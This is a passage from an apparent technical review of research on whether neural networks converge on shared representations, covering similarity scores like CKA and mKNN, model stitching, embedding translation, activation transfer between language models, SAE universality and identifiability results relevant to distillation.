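In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia it grew more slowly, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best pair, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. The trend in debiased CKA also remained. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

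Their evidence is limited. They correctly predicted the drop for LLaMA-1 from the activations of single models, but a similar prediction for Pythia failed. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three sizes fall into perfect order by chance one time in six.

Another of their results is a problem for both hypotheses. Language models have a few extremely large activations, which Huh and colleagues clipped before computing similarities. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN, but without it they were −1.00 and −0.92. Clipping is defensible, since a few extreme values can otherwise dominate every distance. But the reversal shows that even the rise in neighbour agreement, the best-supported finding in this literature, can depend on a preprocessing step.

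### Neighbours, trees and distances

mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. A difference between their results could come from either property. To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. For each model they computed a minimum spanning tree, which connects all 1,024 inputs using the 1,023 links with the smallest total length. They then counted the share of links that two models had in common. All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance after calibration, and larger models generally shared more links. The results followed mKNN almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

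They then weighted each shared link by how well the two models agreed on its length:

w = exp( −|log(d₁ / d₂)| / τ )

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's scaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ makes the weighting stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the average score fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its unweighted value, and mKNN with the same weights fell nearly as much. Weights below 1 can only lower the score, so the more informative result is that stricter weights also flattened its rise with model size. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge, both locally and globally, on which inputs are related, but much less on how far apart they are.

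The global part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the minimum spanning tree measure mostly captures the same information as mKNN with k = 1. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. In nearly all model pairs, there were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but it is unclear whether their number grows with model size.

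Shi and colleagues fit these findings into what they call the lattice representation hypothesis. One test of similarity is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. Matching all distances is the strongest test considered here. Networks that pass it also have their distances in the same order, and networks with the same order have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. Neither the neighbours nor the tree guarantees the other. The derivation from PMI predicts agreement on all distances, while the evidence for the platonic hypothesis comes from neighbours, one of the weaker tests in the lattice. On this account, much of the dispute arises because researchers apply tests of different strength to the same models.

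According to the lattice hypothesis, training conditions also determine which tests two networks reliably pass. Shi and colleagues proved that, in an idealised world like the one in the PMI argument, contrastive learners with two different loss functions come to agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves, no matter how much data they have. In a simulation with 17 billion examples, 94 of 96 pairs agreed exactly on the order of all distances among eight inputs, but none agreed on the distances. A fully shared representation may therefore require a shared objective, even in this idealised world.

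Real networks were further apart than the theory predicts. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks with different loss functions disagreed even on which inputs were neighbours. In pretrained vision and language models, Shi and colleagues stretched or compressed one model's distances using the best-fitting increasing function. In the typical pair, this removed at most a further 0.12% of the mismatch compared with linear rescaling, so a consistent distortion of scale does not explain why the models place inputs differently.

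### From a thousand images to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues question whether 1,024 images are enough for a meaningful test. In such a small set, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the set contains only two cars, for example, both models may match them with each other. With millions of images to choose from, a vision model can match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same model of car.

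They kept the 1,024 images as queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million. The mKNN score between DINOv2 and a language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. Scores between image and text models also stayed stable when k was 1% of the set's size.

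Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale of the test. They also found that the size of the drop depends on the type of pair. A tenfold increase in the number of inputs reduced mKNN to about 27% of its previous value for vision–language pairs, 62% for pairs of vision models, and 98% for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seeds.

The link with capability weakened as well. Among one million images with k = 10, stronger language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2, though the trend returned when k was 1% of the set. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test on 1,024 images with 55 language models. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, recent models fell below the line extrapolated from older ones, and alignment seemed to level off. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks of text prediction and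 common sense. The levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, which suggests that the vision models did not set the limit.

Koepke and colleagues tested what images and text share, using photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and captions of up to 500 words. For each model, they measured the distances between all pairs of photographs or captions, then calculated the rank correlation of these distances between models. The correlation was about 0.82 for two vision models from different families. Vision–language pairs reached only 51% to 58% of the level for vision models. With CKA, which depends mostly on the few strongest directions, they reached 83% to 92% of the vision-model level. Longer captions increased similarity only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the gap.

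Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Their figures suggest a less sharp division. Within single ImageNet classes, the rank correlation for vision–language pairs was 77% to 85% of the level for pairs of vision models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this comparison, vision and language models agree about as well on details within a class as on the relations between classes.

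### Where language models resemble each other

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of their results are CKA scores averaged over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, computed from activations at the last token of each problem.

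In each model, they found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models encode a problem in similar ways but work out the answer differently. But the last layers also have to prepare a specific next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so lower similarity there may not reflect different reasoning. The paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

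Similarity was highest on the problems that most models failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. mKNN showed the same pattern (0.645 and 0.584), as did CKA after Usama and Chang added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The platonic hypothesis does not easily explain this pattern. If models become similar because they represent reality well, they should be most similar on the problems they solve.

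Usama and Chang suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer takes information from earlier tokens. In their account, each model concentrates on particular tokens in its own way when it can solve a problem, but spreads its attention thinly when it cannot. The result is then close to an average of the text, which is much the same in every model. In six models, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in magnitude, but this does not show that diffuse attention causes the similarity.

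The effect also varies a lot by subject. The difference in CKA between hard and easy problems was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for common sense and −0.122 for mathematics. Usama and Chang attribute the reversal in mathematics to the small number of correct methods, which successful models must share. The four differences average only 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all problems together, so much of the overall effect may come from a different mix of subjects among the hard and easy problems.

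They also found that models share some information without using it much. A probe that predicted from one model's activations whether its answers were correct was 66% accurate on other models, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems.

The comparison with untrained networks matters most for interpreting similarity scores. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained models had 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design, and that training drives models apart. The size of the difference is uncertain, because 0.612 is well below most of the paper's other averages for trained models. Some of the CKA is also due to chance, since two networks with 2,048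 neurons per layer that produced pure noise would score about 0.72 on 800 inputs. But mKNN, which has a chance level of about 0.01 here, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435).

A likely reason is that even random layers preserve much of their input. Two problems that share many words or have the same format will get similar activations in any untrained transformer. Calibration by shuffling does not remove this similarity, because it is not due to chance. Showing that training makes networks converge therefore requires an untrained baseline as well as a calibrated score.

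Lower overall similarity after training doesn't mean that models share fewer features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half of the SAE latents were stable in a trained GPT-2, but almost none were in an untrained one. Training could give two models thousands of features in common and still lower their overall similarity if it also gave each model strong features of its own.

### Broad categories and fine-grained concepts

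A rough calculation shows how detailed the shared structure has to be to produce the observed scores. Suppose that two networks sort n inputs into the same categories, with m inputs in each, but that their arrangements within a category are unrelated. All of an input's k nearest neighbours then come from its own category, and the two networks' lists are independent random selections from the other m − 1 members. The expected score is

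mKNN = k / (m − 1)

With k = 10, Huh and colleagues' highest score of 0.16 corresponds to dividing the 1,024 images into 16 categories of about 64. Two networks could reach that score by agreeing on little more than groups such as animals, buildings and maps. The "local" neighbourhoods of the Aristotelian hypothesis are equally broad, because Gröger and colleagues used the same images and the same k. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the data.

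On 15 million images, a score of 0.008 corresponds to about 12,000 categories of 1,250 images each. This estimate of the number of categories is probably too high, since most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues show from the larger sets are near-duplicates that their filter missed. Real categories also differ in size and contain smaller ones. Still, a score below 1% is compatible with agreement on thousands of fairly specific categories, so the fall from 0.135 doesn't prove that images and text share only a few broad ones.

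These scores provide little information about rare concepts. If a property occurs in one input out of 10,000, a set of 1,024 inputs has only about a 10% chance of containing it. The dispute over global convergence doesn't help either, because rare features barely affect CKA. Differences between two networks' distances are also weak evidence of missing concepts, since the networks can encode the same features at different strengths.

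In distillation, the teacher and student are often both language models, so comparisons within one modality are more relevant than comparisons of images with text. Their results are also more encouraging. Koepke and colleagues used six language models from different families to rank the similarity of captions for photographs from the same ImageNet class, and found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between the models. Because such captions differ mostly in details, this agreement suggests that language models share many fine distinctions, at least for everyday objects. However, some of the agreement may reflect which captions have words in common, and untrained networks would probably show that too.

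### Agreement and reality

Even perfect agreement between networks would not settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) bases this objection on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs when they see a dog and also, in poor light, when they see a horse. The state might represent dogs and be an error when a horse causes it, or it might correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light". The pattern of causes fits both descriptions equally well.

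Similarity scores compare patterns of this kind, so a match between two networks cannot show which of these descriptions is correct. For example, if two language models each had a latent that fires on French text and on English text full of accented names, the latents would match perfectly, but the match would not show whether they encode French or accents.

One family of philosophical theories ties what a state represents to its function. In the classic version, which Landau and Keren associate with Ruth Millikan, the function comes from evolution. Artificial networks have no evolutionary history. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory also allows functions to arise through learning, if the state reliably contributes to success. Under this theory, a network could represent dogs in the full sense. To show that it does, researchers would have to trace how later layers use the state and how that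 use leads to right and wrong answers. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying the mechanisms inside networks as well as comparing activations.

Until then, they argue, the evidence supports only the claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They accept that one can read the platonic hypothesis modestly, as a claim about the statistics behind the training data. They object to the stronger reading, which Huh and colleagues invite by comparing their idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. Landau and Keren also cite the work of Gröger and colleagues as a practical example of the problem, but this seems to confuse chance similarity, which calibration can remove, with the question of what a state represents, which no correction to a score can answer.

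Shared training data make the objection more serious. Models trained on the same web pages can learn the same errors and then agree on them as well as on the facts.

The consequences for distillation are more limited, because a student can share a teacher's feature whether or not that feature corresponds to anything real. But if researchers have mislabelled the teacher's feature as "French text", finding its counterpart in the student will not correct the mistake.

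## Whether one network can use another's representations

Similarity scores compare two sets of activations but leave out the weights that process them, so they can't show whether one network could use another's representation. A more direct test is to insert an activation from one network, the donor, into another, the recipient, and check the recipient's output. This test is harder to pass because the recipient's later layers have to produce the right output from a foreign activation. High overall similarity doesn't help if the activation lacks the small part those layers use.

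One network usually needs a map between the two sets of coordinates before it can use the other's representations. In the example with cats and dogs, network B's activations are network A's rotated by 45 degrees, and B's output layer adds the activations of its two neurons. If A's activations go straight into that layer, the sums for the four photographs are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so B can't classify the two with a sum of 0. Rotating A's activations by 45 degrees first lets B classify all four correctly.

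Passing the test shows only that the donor's activation contains the information the recipient uses. Network C's activations work perfectly in A's output layer even though C doesn't represent the setting, because that layer uses only information about the animal.

### Model stitching

Model stitching goes back to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), in which Lenc and Vedaldi proposed joining the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another. Both parts keep their weights, and researchers train only a simple connecting layer, usually a linear map, to make the combined network as accurate as possible. The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus the error of the original network that supplied the last layers.

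Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that they could join image classifiers trained from different seeds at any layer with almost no drop in accuracy. They could also join a classifier trained on labelled images to one that had learned its features without labels. In one such comparison, the drop never exceeded 3 percentage points, although CKA between the networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. A network trained on 10,000 images even improved when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000. Using layers from an untrained network caused a large drop in accuracy, which suggests that the connector alone does not explain the small drops between trained networks.

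However, a trained connector can make stitching an unreliable measure of similarity. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched layers of a network to other layers of the same network. Any sensible measure should rate each layer as most similar to itself, and CKA always did. Stitching with a trained connector did so for only 64% of layers in one type of image classifier and 24% in another. The connectors had learned to produce activations unlike any the receiving layers normally get, but that still produced the right answers.

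Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into trained image classifiers. This can work even though noise contains no information about what a cat looks like, because when each cluster stands for one class, the connector only has to send each cluster to a place that the recipient classifies as that class. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* traces the problem to the usual test, which doesn't check which differences between inputs matter to each network and which it ignores. Two networks can therefore rely on quite different cues and still look compatible.

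Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the connector to reproduce the recipient's own activations, without using the task's correct answers. With this change, every layer was again most similar to itself. For an exchange to be convincing, the connector must therefore be fitted without those answers and have little capacity to compute them.

### Translating text embeddings

Search systems often use embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a method called vec2vec that translates vectors from one such model into the space of another. They trained each translator on a million vectors from each model, computed from separate sets of texts, so no text was embedded by both models.

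vec2vec uses small neural networks to carry each model's vectors into a shared space and out again. Training pushes them towards four goals:

- A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail to do so.
- A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also come back unchanged.
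- Two translated vectors should be as similar to each other as the originals were.

Jha and colleagues then translated the vectors of new texts and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the same text. Between models built on different base networks, it did in 82% to 100% of cases, while untranslated vectors almost never found the right text. (Three of the models were all built on BERT, and among these untranslated vectors already succeeded at least 99% of the time, so translating them adds little evidence.)

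This is stronger evidence than a similarity score computed on known pairs. Matching without pairs can succeed only if both models arrange texts in much the same way, and the arrangement is irregular enough that only one way of aligning them fits well, as with two unlabelled star maps.

The translators did much worse on specialised material. They were trained on questions and Wikipedia text, and when they translated medical records between models with different bases, the translated vectors matched the right record in only 1% to 60% of cases. For one pair of models, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the correct ones but matched the right record only 8% of the time. Medical records presumably lie close together in the space, so a translated vector can be close to the correct one but closer still to a different record's.

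Jha and colleagues also tested whether the target model could use the translations, and the result was similar. They compared each translated record with the target model's vectors for disease names. Between models with different bases, at least one of the ten closest names was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 76% to 100% when the target model embedded the records itself. Translation to and from CLIP, which learned partly from images, was also weaker, with the right text nearest in at most 72% of cases. Training was unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several runs.

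### Plato's Key

An embedding is a network's final output, so these tests don't show whether a network can continue computing from another's activations. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tested this in language models with factual recall. The recipient model normally completes the prompt "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researchers take the donor model's activations at the word "France", map them into the recipient's space, and substitute them for the recipient's activations at "Germany" in one layer. The transfer works if the recipient then outputs "Paris".

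The design relies on a common account of how language models recall facts. Early and middle layers build a description of the subject at its last token, and later layers use it to look up the answer in the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues call this description a key and swap only the key, so the recipient's own later layers have to find the answer.

The map is

z′ = μB + s × R(z − μA)

where z is the donor's activation vector for "France", z′ is the vector that goes into the recipient, μA and μB are the average vectors of donor and recipient, R is a rotation and s is a single number. In words, the map subtracts the donor's average, turns the result, stretches it equally in all directions and adds the recipient's average. R is the best rotation in the Procrustes sense, fitted to both models' vectors for the same facts. The scale s is the ratio of the recipient's overall spread to the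 donor's. (R can include a reflection, and if one model is wider than the other, it also has to add or drop dimensions.)

Most of the objections to stitching don't apply to this map. Fitting it doesn't involve the recipient's answers, and between spaces of equal width it can't change the relative distances between inputs. At a width of 4,096, though, a rotation still has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, half as many as an unrestricted linear map. Testing on new material is therefore essential, and Cheng and colleagues split the facts by subject and fitted the map without the test subjects.

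They used 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, none fine-tuned as assistants. They formed 20 donor-recipient pairs from these models. They fitted each map using fewer than 5,000 of the 8,800 facts, which covered 16 relations, such as countries and their capitals or books and their authors.

The transfer worked for a median of 41% of test facts, ranging from 34% to 46% across the pairs. Random and shuffled rotations never worked for more than 2.2%. To find out how much success was possible, the researchers also inserted the recipient's own activations for "France". These produced "Paris" in a median of only 55% of cases, probably because other parts of the network had already picked up information about Germany. Activations from another network therefore worked about three quarters as well as the recipient's own.

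More flexible maps seldom did better:

| Map | Pairs where it beat the rotation | No significant difference | Pairs where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted linear map (ridge regression) | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Unrestricted linear map, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Small trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Same rotation, scale chosen to minimise squared error | 0 | 7 | 13 |

Regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, which probably makes the inserted activations too weak. Rescaling the linear map removes most of its disadvantage. Extra flexibility brought little benefit with a few thousand training facts, though more data might change that, so the table doesn't seem to establish that models differ only by a rotation.

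The success of a rotation is compatible with the evidence that distances between representations differ across networks, because looking up a fact doesn't require exact distances. The recipient can find "Paris" as long as the rotated vector is close enough to its own vector for France and not too close to its vectors for other countries.

### Chains, compression and forgotten facts

Cheng and colleagues rotated activations from model A into model B's space and from there into model C's. This kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. If each rotation merely fitted the peculiarities of one pair of models, the errors should have added up over the two steps. The rotations are therefore consistent with each other, as they would be if all the models arranged these subjects in roughly the same way.

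The researchers also fitted the rotation using only the 256 strongest directions in each model's activations. The models' layers are typically thousands of numbers wide, yet this kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. Most of the information the recipient model uses therefore lies in a small shared part of the space, but about a quarter of the accuracy depended on weaker directions. Rarer concepts may depend more on these weaker directions, though the experiment didn't test this.

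Cheng and colleagues also studied "dark memories", their term for facts that a model stores but fails to recall. Inserting the donor's rotated activation recovered 18% of them, while the controls recovered at most 1.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). The researchers suggest that a model can fail to recall an answer held in its weights because it forms a poor key.

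Another possibility is that the donor's activation at "France" already contains some information about Paris. The recipient would then partly read off the donor's answer instead of finding its own. The exchange would still succeed, but it would be weaker evidence that the two models look up facts in the same way, and the recovery of dark memories would be less surprising. The accuracy figures alone don't distinguish between the two explanations.

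### What 41% measures

The most important limit on what these figures show about shared features is that each test used only facts that both models could recall. The experiment therefore shows that two models that both know a fact often represent its subject in compatible ways. It doesn't measure how often a second model has the knowledge that the first one has, which the prior about a distilled student requires.

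For each pair, the researchers also chose the donor and recipient layers that worked best on a separate set of validation facts. The 41% is therefore the result for the best layers they found, not typical ones, although using separate facts avoided the inflation that choosing layers on the test facts would have caused.

In nine of the 20 pairs, both models come from the same family and might share training data or design choices. This seems to have mattered little, since the median is 43% for these pairs and 40% for the 11 pairs from different families. However, ten of those 11 pairs include Llama-3.1-8B. If that model is unusually compatible with others, the result would look more general than it is.

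All the tests used one kind of task, in which the subject is a named thing and the answer is a word or short phrase. A concept such as "French text" or "this argument is flawed" may not transfer in the same way. *LatentPort* (2026) provides a little evidence beyond facts. It passed the running memory of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 9-billion-parameter one, and the larger model could then use information from a text given only to the smaller one. But it tested only one pair of models, both from the same family.

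Some readers drew much larger conclusions from these results. Two days after they appeared, the AI researcher Trask (2026) wrote in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that networks are "converging on the same neurons" and that developers spend billions of dollars on near-copies of one AI. He first considers what it would cost companies if 99.99% of their neurons turned out to be repeats, but later states as fact that "99.99% of training is extracting stuff we already have." From this he infers that breakthroughs in distillation should make training far cheaper and that AI progress will probably level off.

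Cheng and colleagues used a rotation to move whole activation vectors between networks. They didn't count neurons, so nothing in their results corresponds to 99.99%. A rotation generally mixes every coordinate with every other, whereas if two networks had the same neurons, reordering them would be enough. Studies that do match neurons find far lower rates. Dravid and colleagues matched between 5% and 17% of neurons in pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. Trask also writes that networks end up with the same neurons when they learn from images instead of text, but Cheng and colleagues tested only language models.

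His claim would be more defensible if it replaced "neurons" with "features". Ognev and colleagues found that four language models shared about four fifths of the regularly used latents in a joint dictionary, which gives this version some support, though their method favours shared latents. But a shared arrangement of well-known countries and authors is weak evidence that models also share the rare features that make up much of a large model's dictionary.

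### Random rotations between small transformers

Rotation is also central to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), which examines whether an SAE trained on one network works on another. McCann compared nine Pythia-70m models that differ only in their seeds, along with several tiny transformers trained to check sequences of brackets. The activations came from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

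McCann applied one Pythia model's SAE directly to another's activations and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean activation, and negative for anything worse. The average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative in most layers. After one fitted rotation, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 without retraining the SAE.

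The fitted rotations looked random. For a rotation R in d dimensions, the distance from making no change at all (the identity matrix I) is

‖R − I‖ = √(2d − 2 tr R)

where tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1,024 = 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99. A mere reshuffling of coordinates that left none in place would give exactly 32 as well, but the nearest reshuffling was hardly closer to R than it would be to a random rotation. The overall pattern of R's eigenvalues also matched that of random rotations.

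This is roughly what one would expect, because networks start from random weights and little in the residual stream favours one set of axes over another, since later weights can undo any rotation. There is also some theoretical support. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, by Ziyin and Chuang, shows that certain deep linear networks trained with stochastic gradient descent learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if their widths, depths and training data differ. Most equally good solutions don't have this property, so the training method must select the ones that do.

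McCann's results on features are harder to interpret, because a high reconstruction score mainly shows that the strongest directions line up. In the bracket networks, random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. A better test is whether each latent fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of latents then had a correlation above 0.5, so a large share still behaved differently in the second model.

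McCann also trained a separate SAE on each model and compared their decoder directions without any rotation. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. The SAEs still failed on each other's models, so McCann concludes that decoder similarity is a misleading measure of universality. McCann's explanation is that the decoder directions are similar but the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

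That explanation is doubtful, because a decoder has to reconstruct activations in their rotated coordinates. If the features had rotated with the activations, a latent's best match would have a cosine of only about 0.16, as expected among 4,096 random directions. The high values may be due to the SAEs starting from the same random weights and changing little in training. McCann trained them on about 65,000 tokens, whereas Ghosh and colleagues found that few latents were reproducible even after 5 million. If so, much of the agreement reflects the starting weights rather than anything the models learned. The warning about comparing decoders without rotating them holds either way.

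McCann's abstract states that the rotation also transfers steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. But the experiments applied steering vectors from one model to others without rotating them. In Pythia, this changed the other models' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls the effect inverted, but the measure has no sign, so it shows that the effect was larger but not whether it was reversed. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of the work, first mentions the benefit of rotating the vectors among the predictions still to be tested.

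Networks with matching activations also didn't necessarily rely on their parts in the same way. McCann aligned the bracket networks' weights as well as possible, then used the harm from removing each component of one network to predict the harm in another. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the networks gave almost identical answers.

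## Whether matching outputs forces matching representations

Distillation trains a student to match its teacher's outputs, but even a close match may not force their internal representations to match. Networks A and C, for example, gave the same answers with different representations. For the last layer of many networks, however, identical output probabilities do force the representations to agree up to a linear map. Real students only approximate their teachers' outputs, so how far this result applies to them depends on what happens when outputs are similar but not identical.

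### Identical outputs

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the theorem for networks that compute their output probabilities as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the last layer's representation of the input x, a list of m numbers. Each possible output y has a list of m weights, g(y), called its unembedding. The dot product f(x) · g(y) is that output's score, or logit, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and most image classifiers have this form. The two networks can differ in depth and design, but their last layers must have the same width.

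The theorem also requires enough variety among the outputs, which researchers call the diversity condition. When the unembedding of a reference output y₀ is subtracted from all the others, the differences g(y) − g(y₀) must span all m dimensions, so there must be at least m + 1 outputs. GPT-2 has more than enough outputs, because its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and its layers are far narrower. Networks A and C have two neurons in the last layer, so they would need three outputs. They have only two, so the theorem doesn't rule them out.

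The proof takes four steps.

1. Take the logarithm of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities. The denominators cancel, which leaves log(p(yᵢ | x) / p(y₀ | x)) = f(x) · (g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)).
2. If a second network, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then f(x) · (g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(yᵢ) − g′(y₀)).
3. Choose m outputs whose differences are linearly independent, and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, D and D′. The m equations become Dᵀf(x) = D′ᵀf′(x).
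4. Since D is invertible, f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Dᵀ)⁻¹D′ᵀ.

The matrix A doesn't depend on x, so the same linear map relates the two representations for every input. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the probabilities it produces determine its parameters. Neural networks are not identifiable, since swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. Roeder and colleagues proved a weaker property, linear identifiability, which means that the probabilities determine the last layer's representation up to an invertible linear map.

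This would settle the question about concepts for the last layer. Suppose f is the teacher, f′ is the student, and the direction w detects French text in the teacher's representation. Since w · f(x) = (Aᵀw) · f′(x), the direction Aᵀw detects it equally well in the student's.

But the theorem requires exactly equal probabilities for every input, and separately trained networks never achieve this. It also covers only the layer just before the output probabilities. Most of the evidence on shared SAE latents and transferred activations comes from earlier layers, for which nobody has a comparable result.

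Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real training approaches the ideal case. In a simple classification task with 18 classes and a two-dimensional last layer, mean CCA between two networks rose to about 1 within roughly 4,000 training steps. In networks that learned to match the top and bottom patches of photographs, mean CCA rose with the amount of training data and the number of hidden neurons. The last layers of four sizes of GPT-2 were also more alike than three of their earlier layers. The GPT-2 result fits the theorem but does not test it directly, because the four models have different widths and give different probabilities.

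### Almost identical outputs

The usual measure of how far a student's probabilities, p′, are from its teacher's, p, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y | x) × log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) )

The sum runs over all outputs, and researchers average it over inputs. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and standard distillation trains the student to make it small.

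Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations. For any positive value, however small, they can construct two networks whose KL divergence is below it but whose last layers are far from any linear relation:

1. In the first network, give all the unembeddings the same length, ρ, but different directions. Place each input's representation closest to the unembedding of the output that the network should predict.
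2. For the second network, keep the same set of unembeddings but assign them to different outputs.
3. Move each input's representation along with the unembedding of its predicted output, keeping its length and the angle between the two.
4. Lengthen all the unembeddings in both networks.

In two dimensions, the unembeddings look like the spokes of a wheel. Suppose there are five, 72 degrees apart. Going round the wheel, they belong to cat, dog, horse, truck and ship in the first network, and to cat, truck, dog, ship and horse in the second. Each label is equally common, and every photograph has a representation of length 1 that points along the spoke for its label. Both networks then give the correct label the highest logit, ρ, but the labels with the next-highest logits differ. For a photograph of a cat, these are dog and ship in the first network, and truck and horse in the second.

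As the spokes get longer, the correct label takes nearly all the probability, and the disagreement about the others hardly affects the KL divergence:

| Length of spokes, ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.00004 | 0 |

Only the unembeddings change in the last step. The representations stay where they were, with no linear relation between them at all.

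The two networks also differ in the concepts they encode. In the first, a straight line separates the three animals from the two vehicles, so a linear probe can read "animal" from the last layer. In the second, the dog lies between the truck and the ship, so no straight line separates the two groups. If the second network were a student of the first, it would match its teacher's outputs almost exactly but would not encode "animal" as a direction in the last layer.

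Nielsen and colleagues simulated their own version of this construction. As they increased the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA stayed at about 0.001.

They also found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers, trained on the same ten kinds of object. One classifier placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The two had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean CCA was only 0.55. Their outputs also differed substantially, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The example therefore shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but it doesn't show that this happens in trained networks with nearly identical outputs.

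The construction also relies on both networks being almost certain of every answer. Text is less predictable. When several next tokens are plausible, a student has to give each of them roughly the right probability, which constrains how it arranges them. But most of the 50,000 tokens still have tiny probabilities, and the KL divergence barely constrains those.

### Logit distance

The KL divergence is insensitive to unlikely outputs because it weights each output's error by its probability. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, studied a measure that gives every output the same weight:

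d² = average over x of Σ (u(y) − u′(y))²

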